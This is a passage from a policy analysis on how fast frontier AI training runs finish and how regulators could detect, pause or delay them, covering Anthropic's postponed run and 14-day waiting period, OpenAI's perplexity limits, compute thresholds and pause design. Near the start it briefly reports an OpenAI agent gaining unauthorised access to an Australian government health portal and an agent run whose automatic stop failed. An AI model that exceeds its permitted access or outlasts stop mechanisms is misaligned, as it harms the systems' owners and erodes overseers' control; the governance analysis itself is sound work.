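| Attack on Hugging Face: the ExploitGym test | 8 days | less than 6 hours | new runs blocked by the next day |
| Attack on Hugging Face: training the research model | 8 days | up to 6 days after the alert | 4 more days to find the last checkpoint |
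| Agent reaches a chatbot, 20 September | 15 minutes | about 2.5 hours, including the manual halt | automatic stop fails |

Once someone had decided to stop a run, stopping it took hours at most. An enforcer that takes 30 days to respond would therefore gain less than a day from being able to stop runs faster. It would gain far more from earlier detection and the authority to act without a long investigation.

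OpenAI's detection times don't apply directly to enforcing a compute limit. The company had to recognise unusual behaviour among huge numbers of ordinary agent actions, but it always knew which training runs it was doing and how large they were. An outside enforcer would first have to discover the run, possibly while the developer was hiding it. Its decision would then be simpler, because a FLOP count is less open to dispute than an agent's odd behaviour.

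Disclosure added further delay. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health services portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. The government therefore learned of the access 84 days after it happened and 30 days after OpenAI discovered it.

A regulator could avoid some of this delay if it received a developer's alerts at the same time as the developer's staff and could order a pause if the staff hadn't ruled out a violation within 30 minutes. The regulator would still depend on a monitoring system that the developer built and could switch off. That might be acceptable for a company that wants to comply, as OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did here. Anthropic later also delayed pretraining its next model, and it has said that it wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable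 way to coordinate the pace of development.

An enforcer would also need to know when a pause ends. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. In those 22 days, 100,000 H100s could have completed about three quarters of a 10^26 FLOP run while the public still thought training had stopped.

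## Anthropic's delayed start and the proposed waiting period between models

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of its next pretraining run and that, for two weeks after finishing a frontier model, it would not use that model to develop a better one. If a developer follows rules like these, nobody has to catch a run in time to stop it partway. Run length still matters, because a fixed delay takes up a much larger share of a short development cycle than of a long one.

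The reasoning comes from two essays by Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wanted developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not to halt. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked for one lasting six months (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). The models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

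### The postponed run

The second essay appeared on 30 November. Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The Associated Press reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

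Postponing a run has a clear advantage over halting it, because no checkpoint exists yet for anyone to steal or resume. If the aim is to protect the weights, it makes sense to finish the security measures before training begins.

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead over China. The finished model will probably be delayed by less than six weeks, because the delay applies to one pretraining run and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with smaller experiments in the meantime. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, they improve by about 13% in six weeks, which shortens a 90-day run to 79 days. The model is then finished 31 days late instead of 42. At 9x a year, the loose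 reading of METR's findings used earlier, it is finished 22 days late.

### The waiting period

Amodei's larger worry is recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for example by having models write code that filters training data. In the extreme case, each model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

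Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes the essay's two proposals in full. Under the first, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety and security work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the delay could grow over time.

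The second proposal is for Congress to pass a law setting a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could increase the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including the waiting period. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and "pacing the frontier", by which Amodei means that the authorities could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A power to block training would work best for short runs if the risk assessment were due before the first update.

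### How much a fixed wait slows development

A development cycle here means the time from the start of training one model to the start of training its successor. Suppose that work on the successor can't begin until the new model has finished its wait. Then

new cycle = old cycle + waiting period

| Cycle without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
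| 14 days | 2.0 times as long | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 3.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 90 days | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 180 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 270 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

A 60-day wait lengthens a 180-day cycle by a third, so a developer that could have made four models every two years makes three. It lengthens a 14-day cycle to 74 days, which cuts output from 26 models a year to five. Frontier developers don't seem to work nearly that fast today, but 500,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days, which would leave eight days of a 14-day cycle for research. Buying more chips can't shorten the wait, so a series of models that each help to build the next can include at most six a year under a 60-day rule and four under a 90-day rule.

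These figures are upper limits, because the developer doesn't have to stand idle. Its staff can keep working with the previous model, which has already served its wait. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, and the research takes longer than the wait, the time lost is

time lost = waiting period × (1 − 1/k)

With k at 1.2, a 60-day wait sets the work back only 10 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait sets it back a little over two. The 60-day wait sets it back 30 days with k at 2, and 48 with k at 5. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model is only a slightly better research assistant than the last, and much more once new models greatly speed up the work. This fits the comparison with a control rod quite well. A developer could still train several models during one wait with help from the old one, but none of them could contribute to a successor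 until its own wait had ended.

At present, a 14-day wait for the newest model would slow Anthropic only modestly. The Times of Israel's *A machine without a Sabbath* says that METR found progress on benchmarks at Anthropic running at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, a complete ban on using AI for capability research would reduce progress to about 1.2 times the earlier pace, a slowdown of a little under 40%, and a 14-day wait is much less restrictive than a complete ban. But Anthropic expects AI's contribution to grow. On 10 November it told American financial regulators that it had met its own threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI development, a judgement based partly on the models it expects to build next.

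A wait also gives outsiders a minimum time to react, however fast the training was. An authority that needs 30 days to respond can't stop a six-day run, but it could study the finished model and still have 30 days left of a 60-day wait. Anthropic's 14 days would be too short for that. But the model exists during the wait, so somebody could steal it, and a developer that hid the run wouldn't observe the wait.

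### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches, the blog that questioned whether anyone could confirm the original November date, also found some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic said in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But investors can't check the dates from the prospectus, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for the run to start.

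The 14-day rule is harder to check than the delay. An inspector could in principle see that a cluster isn't pretraining a model. But during the wait, Anthropic may run the new model without limit for safety research, and the chips would look much the same if staff were using it to design the next model. Inspectors could use probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's to distinguish training from inference, but not to determine what the inference is for.

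Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work, as Tech Trenches points out. The line is often unclear, because training a programming model not to cheat on its tests makes it safer and may also make it a better programmer. Exempting safety work still makes sense, since the wait is mainly for studying the new model, but someone other than the developer needs to decide which projects qualify.

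A law would also have to define when training ends. If the waiting period started after pretraining, the RL stage could use up most of it. That stage might last 51 days for a 10^26 FLOP model on 16,000 H100s, leaving nine days of a 60-day wait. If the waiting period started only after all training, staff could use a late checkpoint for research before it began, unless the rule also covered checkpoints. Anthropic's trial restricts only what Anthropic does, so if the company released a model to customers within the 14 days, a rival with access could use it to improve its own models.

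Amodei answers most doubts about verification by proposing embedded evaluators. In his September essay he proposed that every frontier company give a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and he compared these teams to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says they would be free to publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this on its own, OpenAI followed, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

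Evaluators could be well placed to verify a delay. They could see the schedule before it changed, confirm each week that the run hadn't begun and record the day it did. They could also read the records of what staff asked a new model to do during its waiting period. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, when the company was presumably still planning to start in November, so they may have been able to learn the original start date.

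Evaluators can only testify to what the company lets them see and publish. Anthropic redacted much of the detail in METR's findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. A company might call the start date of a large run confidential, so its agreement with evaluators would have to say that they may report it. Mowshowitz also supports risk assessments and audits, but he thinks a company could comply with them only on paper unless somebody can reject them.

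### Rivals and regulators

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that Google was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that each week of restraint lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to go first. It notes that because of this pressure, OpenAI's safety rules have since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

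Anthropic hasn't slowed everything down. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the second. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they evidently didn't panic.

Amodei wants the wait of 60 to 90 days to be compulsory so that rivals have to follow it too. Companies can't easily agree on a common pace, because competition law may forbid it. He has suggested limited exemptions from that law for cooperation on safety. For China, he relies on negotiation and controls on chip exports.

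Some critics worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and shut out competitors.

The second objection is weaker for the waiting period than for most regulation. The wait covers only models well ahead of existing ones, and a company may sell its model during the wait, so a start-up trying to catch up would lose nothing. The first objection is more serious. A fixed wait of 60 days gives officials little room for favouritism, but an agency that can extend it "substantially" could hold one company back for years while its rivals moved ahead. Congress could require a judge to approve long extensions, as Anthropic's draft bill requires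 for suspending a model.

The two most important governments, the United States and China, have not shown much interest in using such a power. Nautilus reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Some American legislators would go much further than Amodei. Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, has summed up his position on recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "Ban RSI".

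### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises the argument, even a system designed to follow human intentions might be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards and people's abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

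OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. When a model reads a passage, it gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as picking at random from eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The average in the exponent is the training loss, which developers already track throughout pretraining.

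Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as the basis for a training limit because it accounts for improvements in algorithms, which weaken a FLOP threshold over time. A developer could also measure perplexity at every checkpoint and stop when the model reached the threshold, whether that took six days or six months. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

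It also has serious gaps. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed it on 22 November, concedes that companies' figures would be hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A large RL run could therefore make a model much more capable without moving it towards the threshold. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

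Diario TI says the two plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, which gives no number that a company could exceed. Altman did say in an accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that this was a "high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot.

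OpenAI's best argument for common standards comes from its own pause in September. The company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it didn't know whether its rivals were taking similar care. Evaluators embedded at every company could provide that information.

### Too slow or not slow enough

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warn that even if everybody slowed down, society would wait longer for benefits such as new treatments for disease. They would rather develop the tools for pacing now and use them only if automated AI research proves as dangerous as its developers fear. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have asked their government to support work on such tools. A waiting period suits this cautious approach because it has little downside until new models start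 to speed up research a great deal.

Häggström thinks Amodei's offer is nearly worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. Over the same six generations, a 60-day wait would add 360 days and a 90-day wait would add 540, which is about the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. A 14-day wait would take 26 generations to add a year. Häggström acknowledges the longer proposal but objects that Amodei won't adopt it unless his competitors have to.

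Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not anyone else does. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it against him. Häggström and Amodei disagree about whether one company's restraint would do any good, and about whether careful work can make AI safe at all. Amodei believes it can, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

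Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this or how Amodei would notice if he were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined it, which can't be determined from the argument about rivals. If he would, his objection to a pause is mainly that nobody can yet enforce one. Otherwise, better verification might make longer waits possible but wouldn't persuade him to stop.

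## Choosing thresholds, reporting dates and the length of a pause

A rule about training might set a waiting period, require a report or ban a run outright. For any such rule, legislators must choose how much compute triggers it, when developers have to report, when it takes effect and how long any pause lasts. These choices all depend on how quickly a developer can finish a run.

### How high to set the threshold

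A lower threshold gives earlier warning of a large run, but it adds less warning when the run is short. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would take 145 days. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and 10^26 on day 29, so the lower threshold gives 26 more days of warning. With 500,000 chips, the whole run takes 29 days and the lower threshold gives only five more days.

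The lower threshold also covers many more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and only two exceeded 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one.

The count at 10^26 FLOP could rise even faster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 such models by 2026, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator would then have to deal with at least 120 new models in two years, or more than one a week. The projection for 2030 depends heavily on how much companies invest and how many of them train large models:

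| Scenario for 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster | Notable models released that year | Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | All models so far above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

These figures leave out models that companies never announce. They also count a model and its later RL versions as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

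As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold also exempts increasingly capable models from reporting. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a run just under a 10^26 FLOP threshold three years from now will produce a model about as good as one that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today. But that model will be further behind the best models than a 10^26 FLOP model is now, because the largest runs are growing too, by 4.6x a year in Epoch AI's median scenario.

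Legislators could keep the threshold fixed, lower it as algorithms improve, or tie it to the size of the largest run. The table shows the result of each option after three years if the largest run at the start is 10^27 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold after three years | Compute needed today for an equally good model | Time to reach the threshold on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it at 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 29 days |
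| Lower it so that it always marks the same ability | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 1 day |
| Keep it at a tenth of the largest run | 9.7 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^29 | 7.7 years |

An authority that lowers the threshold has to catch ever shorter runs. If it ties the threshold to the largest run instead, its workload stays steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that each year through 2028, 14 to 16 new models will come within a factor of ten of the largest run. But the authority would then ignore models far more capable than the ones that first worried it.

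*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they also make capable models feasible for start-ups and universities, which a lower threshold would burden. Regulators might raise it if they learn that the models it covers are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself.

It seems reasonable for a reporting threshold to follow the size of the largest training run, because officials mainly want to see new abilities early. A ban has to prevent a particular level of ability, so its threshold must fall as better algorithms reach that level with less compute. Nobody can write the schedule for lowering it into law in advance, because the rate of algorithmic progress is too uncertain. Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8x to 5.3x a year, so after three years lawmakers would have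 to divide the threshold by anywhere from 6 to 149.

### When developers should report

Developers can report a run before it starts, when it reaches set fractions of the threshold, or after it ends. The table compares these options for a run of 10^26 FLOP at constant speed, assuming that the developer reports on the day the duty arises and that the authority then needs 30 days to decide and act.

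| Report | 180-day run: report arrives | 180-day run: authority acts | 6-day run: report arrives | 6-day run: authority acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | 30 days before | before any training | 30 days before | before any training |
| At 10% of the threshold | day 18 | day 48, with 27% done | hour 14 | 25 days after the end |
| At 50% | day 90 | day 120, with 67% done | day 3 | 27 days after the end |
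| At 100% | day 180 | 30 days after the end | day 6 | 30 days after the end |

Staged reports work well for the slow run, but for the fast one, reporting at 10% instead of 100% gains the authority only five days in which to decide and act.

Staged reports show how fast a developer is training. If it reports completing 10% of a 10^26 FLOP run on day 18 and 50% on day 90, it has done 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 72 days and will finish around day 180 unless it adds chips.

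Requiring a report when a run reaches 10% of a 10^26 FLOP threshold would produce many false alarms, because many runs stop between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. By Kumar and Manning's count, about 28 of the 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 had stayed below 10^26. Their median forecast is that about half of the models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 will have stayed below 10^26. A report at 50% would raise fewer false alarms but leave less time before the run reaches the threshold.

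Advance notices produce false alarms of their own, because developers change their plans. Anthropic would have given notice of a run in November and then postponed it. But later reports are more useful if each notice states the planned size of the run. A developer that announced 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then passes 5 × 10^25 has either misjudged its run or lied about it, and either gives inspectors a reason to visit.

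Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can calculate a run's compute cheaply and before training begins. Secrecy is a bigger problem. An advance notice with a date and a size would help a rival guess when the next model will appear and how good it will be, so officials would have to guard it carefully. A report after the run reveals much less if the company is about to release the model anyway. It comes too late to stop the run, but it includes the actual total, which officials can use to check the earlier estimates.

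The best time for a developer to give advance notice may be when it commits the chips and money for pretraining. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose this timing for the EU in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Notice would then usually come well before the deadline now in European law. The commitment also produces contracts, so the developer couldn't easily claim later that it hadn't yet decided.

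A developer hiding a run won't report it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests usage reports from data centres, along with approval before training and checks before release. Usage reports would help less if the developer owned the data centre.

### Announcing a ban without starting a rush

Legislatures debate in public, so developers will usually know about a ban before it takes effect. If the ban stops all large runs on a certain date, developers have a reason to finish theirs before then. If it exempts runs already under way, they only have to start before then.

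Suppose a ban on training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more takes effect 90 days after its announcement. If runs already under way are not exempt, a developer with 16,000 H100s that starts immediately gets only halfway through a 10^26 FLOP run before the deadline, while one with 500,000 has time to complete 15. If they are exempt, the smaller developer can also finish its run, even if it starts the day before the deadline.

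Companies have responded to similar incentives before. In 1994, Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic rifles for civilians but exempted those already made, and manufacturers raised production sharply before the ban began. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict limits for new power plants and spared most existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running for decades. A rush before a deadline could do more harm in AI, because a developer that trains just one model in time can copy it without limit, while a factory has to make each rifle separately.

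The EU's AI Act provides a weaker test of whether developers rush to beat a deadline, because its testing and reporting duties cost them far less than a ban would. The Act gave models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that date, so it evidently didn't think the extra time was worth hurrying for.

Tax authorities sometimes prevent a rush to beat a change by applying it from the moment they announce it. A ban could likewise apply to new runs from its announcement and exempt only those already under way. Developers would have to declare each exempt run's planned total compute and end date, or they could keep an old run going indefinitely with more data or another RL stage. Since large runs seldom make sense beyond about nine months, the exemption would then expire fairly soon.

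There are good arguments for exempting runs that began before a ban takes effect. Stopping a run that is 90% complete wastes most of its cost and still leaves an almost finished checkpoint. Legislators may also need the exemption to win the industry's support. But a ban without exemptions is easier to enforce, because every large run after the effective date is illegal and inspectors don't have to prove when it began.

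### What a six-month pause would achieve

The best-known proposal for a pause is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to agree on shared safety rules in the meantime. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if developers wouldn't do this. Developers did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

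The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter might not have delayed some developers' next large training run. Six months was almost twice as long as the 95 days GPT-4 took to train, but developers also spend a lot of time between large runs. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, came out almost two years after the letter.

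One can estimate the delay from a pause that only forbids new runs. Suppose a developer starts a large run every G days and an unexpected pause lasts P days, where P is less than G. The chance that the pause includes a planned start is P/G, and it would delay that start by P/2 on average, so

average delay = P² ÷ (2 × G)

A six-month pause delays a developer that starts one large run a year by only 45 days on average. The average delay grows with the square of the pause's length, so a one-year pause would delay the same developer by six months. A developer that starts a run every 90 days can't avoid a six-month pause, and its next run would start 137 days late on average.

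The effect also depends on whether the pause applies to runs already under way. If it does, each run is delayed by the full six months and then continues from its last checkpoint. If they are exempt, a nine-month run that began the day before the pause would continue for about three months after the pause ended.

A pause is also harder to enforce if it is shorter than a training run. A violator that secretly starts a nine-month run during a six-month pause has to hide it only until the pause ends, because training after that looks lawful. To detect the violation afterwards, inspectors would need proof of the start date, such as the log that Shavit wanted owners to make before the first update.

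Critics also argue that developers would keep buying chips during a pause and train faster afterwards. In Epoch AI's median scenario, spending on the largest cluster triples each year and computing speed per dollar grows 1.3x, so the cluster becomes about 3.9 times as fast each year. The table applies this growth rate to a developer that was about to start a 100-day run when the pause began.

| Length of pause | Length of the run afterwards, with the faster cluster | With algorithms improving 3x a year as well | Delay to the finished model in that case |
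|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 51 days | 29 days | 111 days |
| 1 year | 26 days | 9 days | 274 days |
| 2 years | 7 days | less than a day | 631 days |

However many chips the developer accumulates, it can make up at most the 100 days that the run would have taken, so the pause still delays that model considerably. But the critics are right that runs become harder to stop. After a six-month pause, an authority that needs 30 days to respond would be slightly too late to stop the run.

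Even without a pause, companies would probably buy many of these chips and use them to train several models in turn, each somewhat larger than the last. After a pause, they might go straight to the largest. With runs growing by 4.6x a year, skipping six months would add a 2.1x jump in compute, and researchers would miss the chance to study a model in between. But a long pause might discourage investment, since companies buy chips partly to train better models. Epoch AI's scenarios don't include the effects of regulation, so they don't show whether this would happen. A pause that also stopped the production of chips for training, like the one Fithian and his co-authors propose, would avoid most of the problem.

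### Rules for companies instead of training runs

All of these choices assume that training compute is the right thing to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering and did better when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

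*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 FLOP if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer. A developer with 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP of training in seven hours.

Automated research makes the problem worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a model above the threshold that helps discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. They ask whether the successor should be covered, and whether it should be if people contributed much of the discovery. It is also unclear how to count training if a model keeps learning after its release. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

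Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where the law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly. A covered company might have to disclose new abilities at regular intervals and report any decision likely to make its systems much more capable. Nobody would have to define what counts as a new model or notice that a run had begun, so the duties would apply equally to runs of six days and nine months.

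A spending test could miss a large run. At $31,000 each, 16,000 H100s cost about $500 million, and they can complete 10^26 FLOP in 181 days. A developer that rents pays only for the time it uses, so at the same hourly price per chip it could rent 100,000 chips and finish in 29 days without spending more. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to recognize when companies split their spending among subsidiaries to evade the test. They admit that their approach wouldn't be enough if models well behind the frontier became dangerous. A spending test also determines only who has to follow the rules, so a ban on training would need another measure of what is forbidden.

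Legislators could use dangerous abilities as that measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for these abilities, and that abilities are hardest to judge during training. Testing a model could easily take longer than a six-day run.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist and Khan work, proposed limits on activities. It would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, new applications or serving customers. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to prepare guidelines now, including on how much human oversight automated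 research requires.

This approach doesn't depend on stopping a run in time, but officials would need to know what a company's models and researchers are doing every week, and they currently know little about this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on signs of automated research. IFP also doesn't specify which activities the thresholds should cover.

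Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of them. Heim and Koessler see a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, with tests then determining what precautions each model needs. A cloud company can verify compute without learning a developer's secrets, and a developer that avoids the threshold by training less usually gets a weaker model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of regulation. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* agrees that they spare smaller developers this burden, but says they are unlikely to be a complete solution in the long run.

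Part of this defence is now out of date. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually used about 1% as much. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that later training took 10 to 20% of the total. Heim and Koessler did say that improvements after pretraining could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, and they suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for future gains. They doubted that such methods would let a model skip several generations.

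Compute still limits developers, whatever they use it for. OpenAI lists compute among the factors limiting its research and expects it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. This is a stronger argument for controlling chips than for setting a threshold for each run, because a company can use the same chips for pretraining, RL, experiments or inference.

Both sides see a use for thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a sensible intermediate step would be a law that applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and regulates the company as a whole. Ansari considers thresholds necessary but insufficient. A national law could use spending to decide which companies must disclose their research, and compute to decide which runs they must announce.

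Rivals negotiating a treaty have fewer options, because a government that wants to cheat can falsify spending records and choose which models to submit for testing. Inspectors can still count chips and measure what they do. Controls on inference can't yet substitute for this. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already rely on technology in commercial use, but rated none of the 20 adequate against a capable state.
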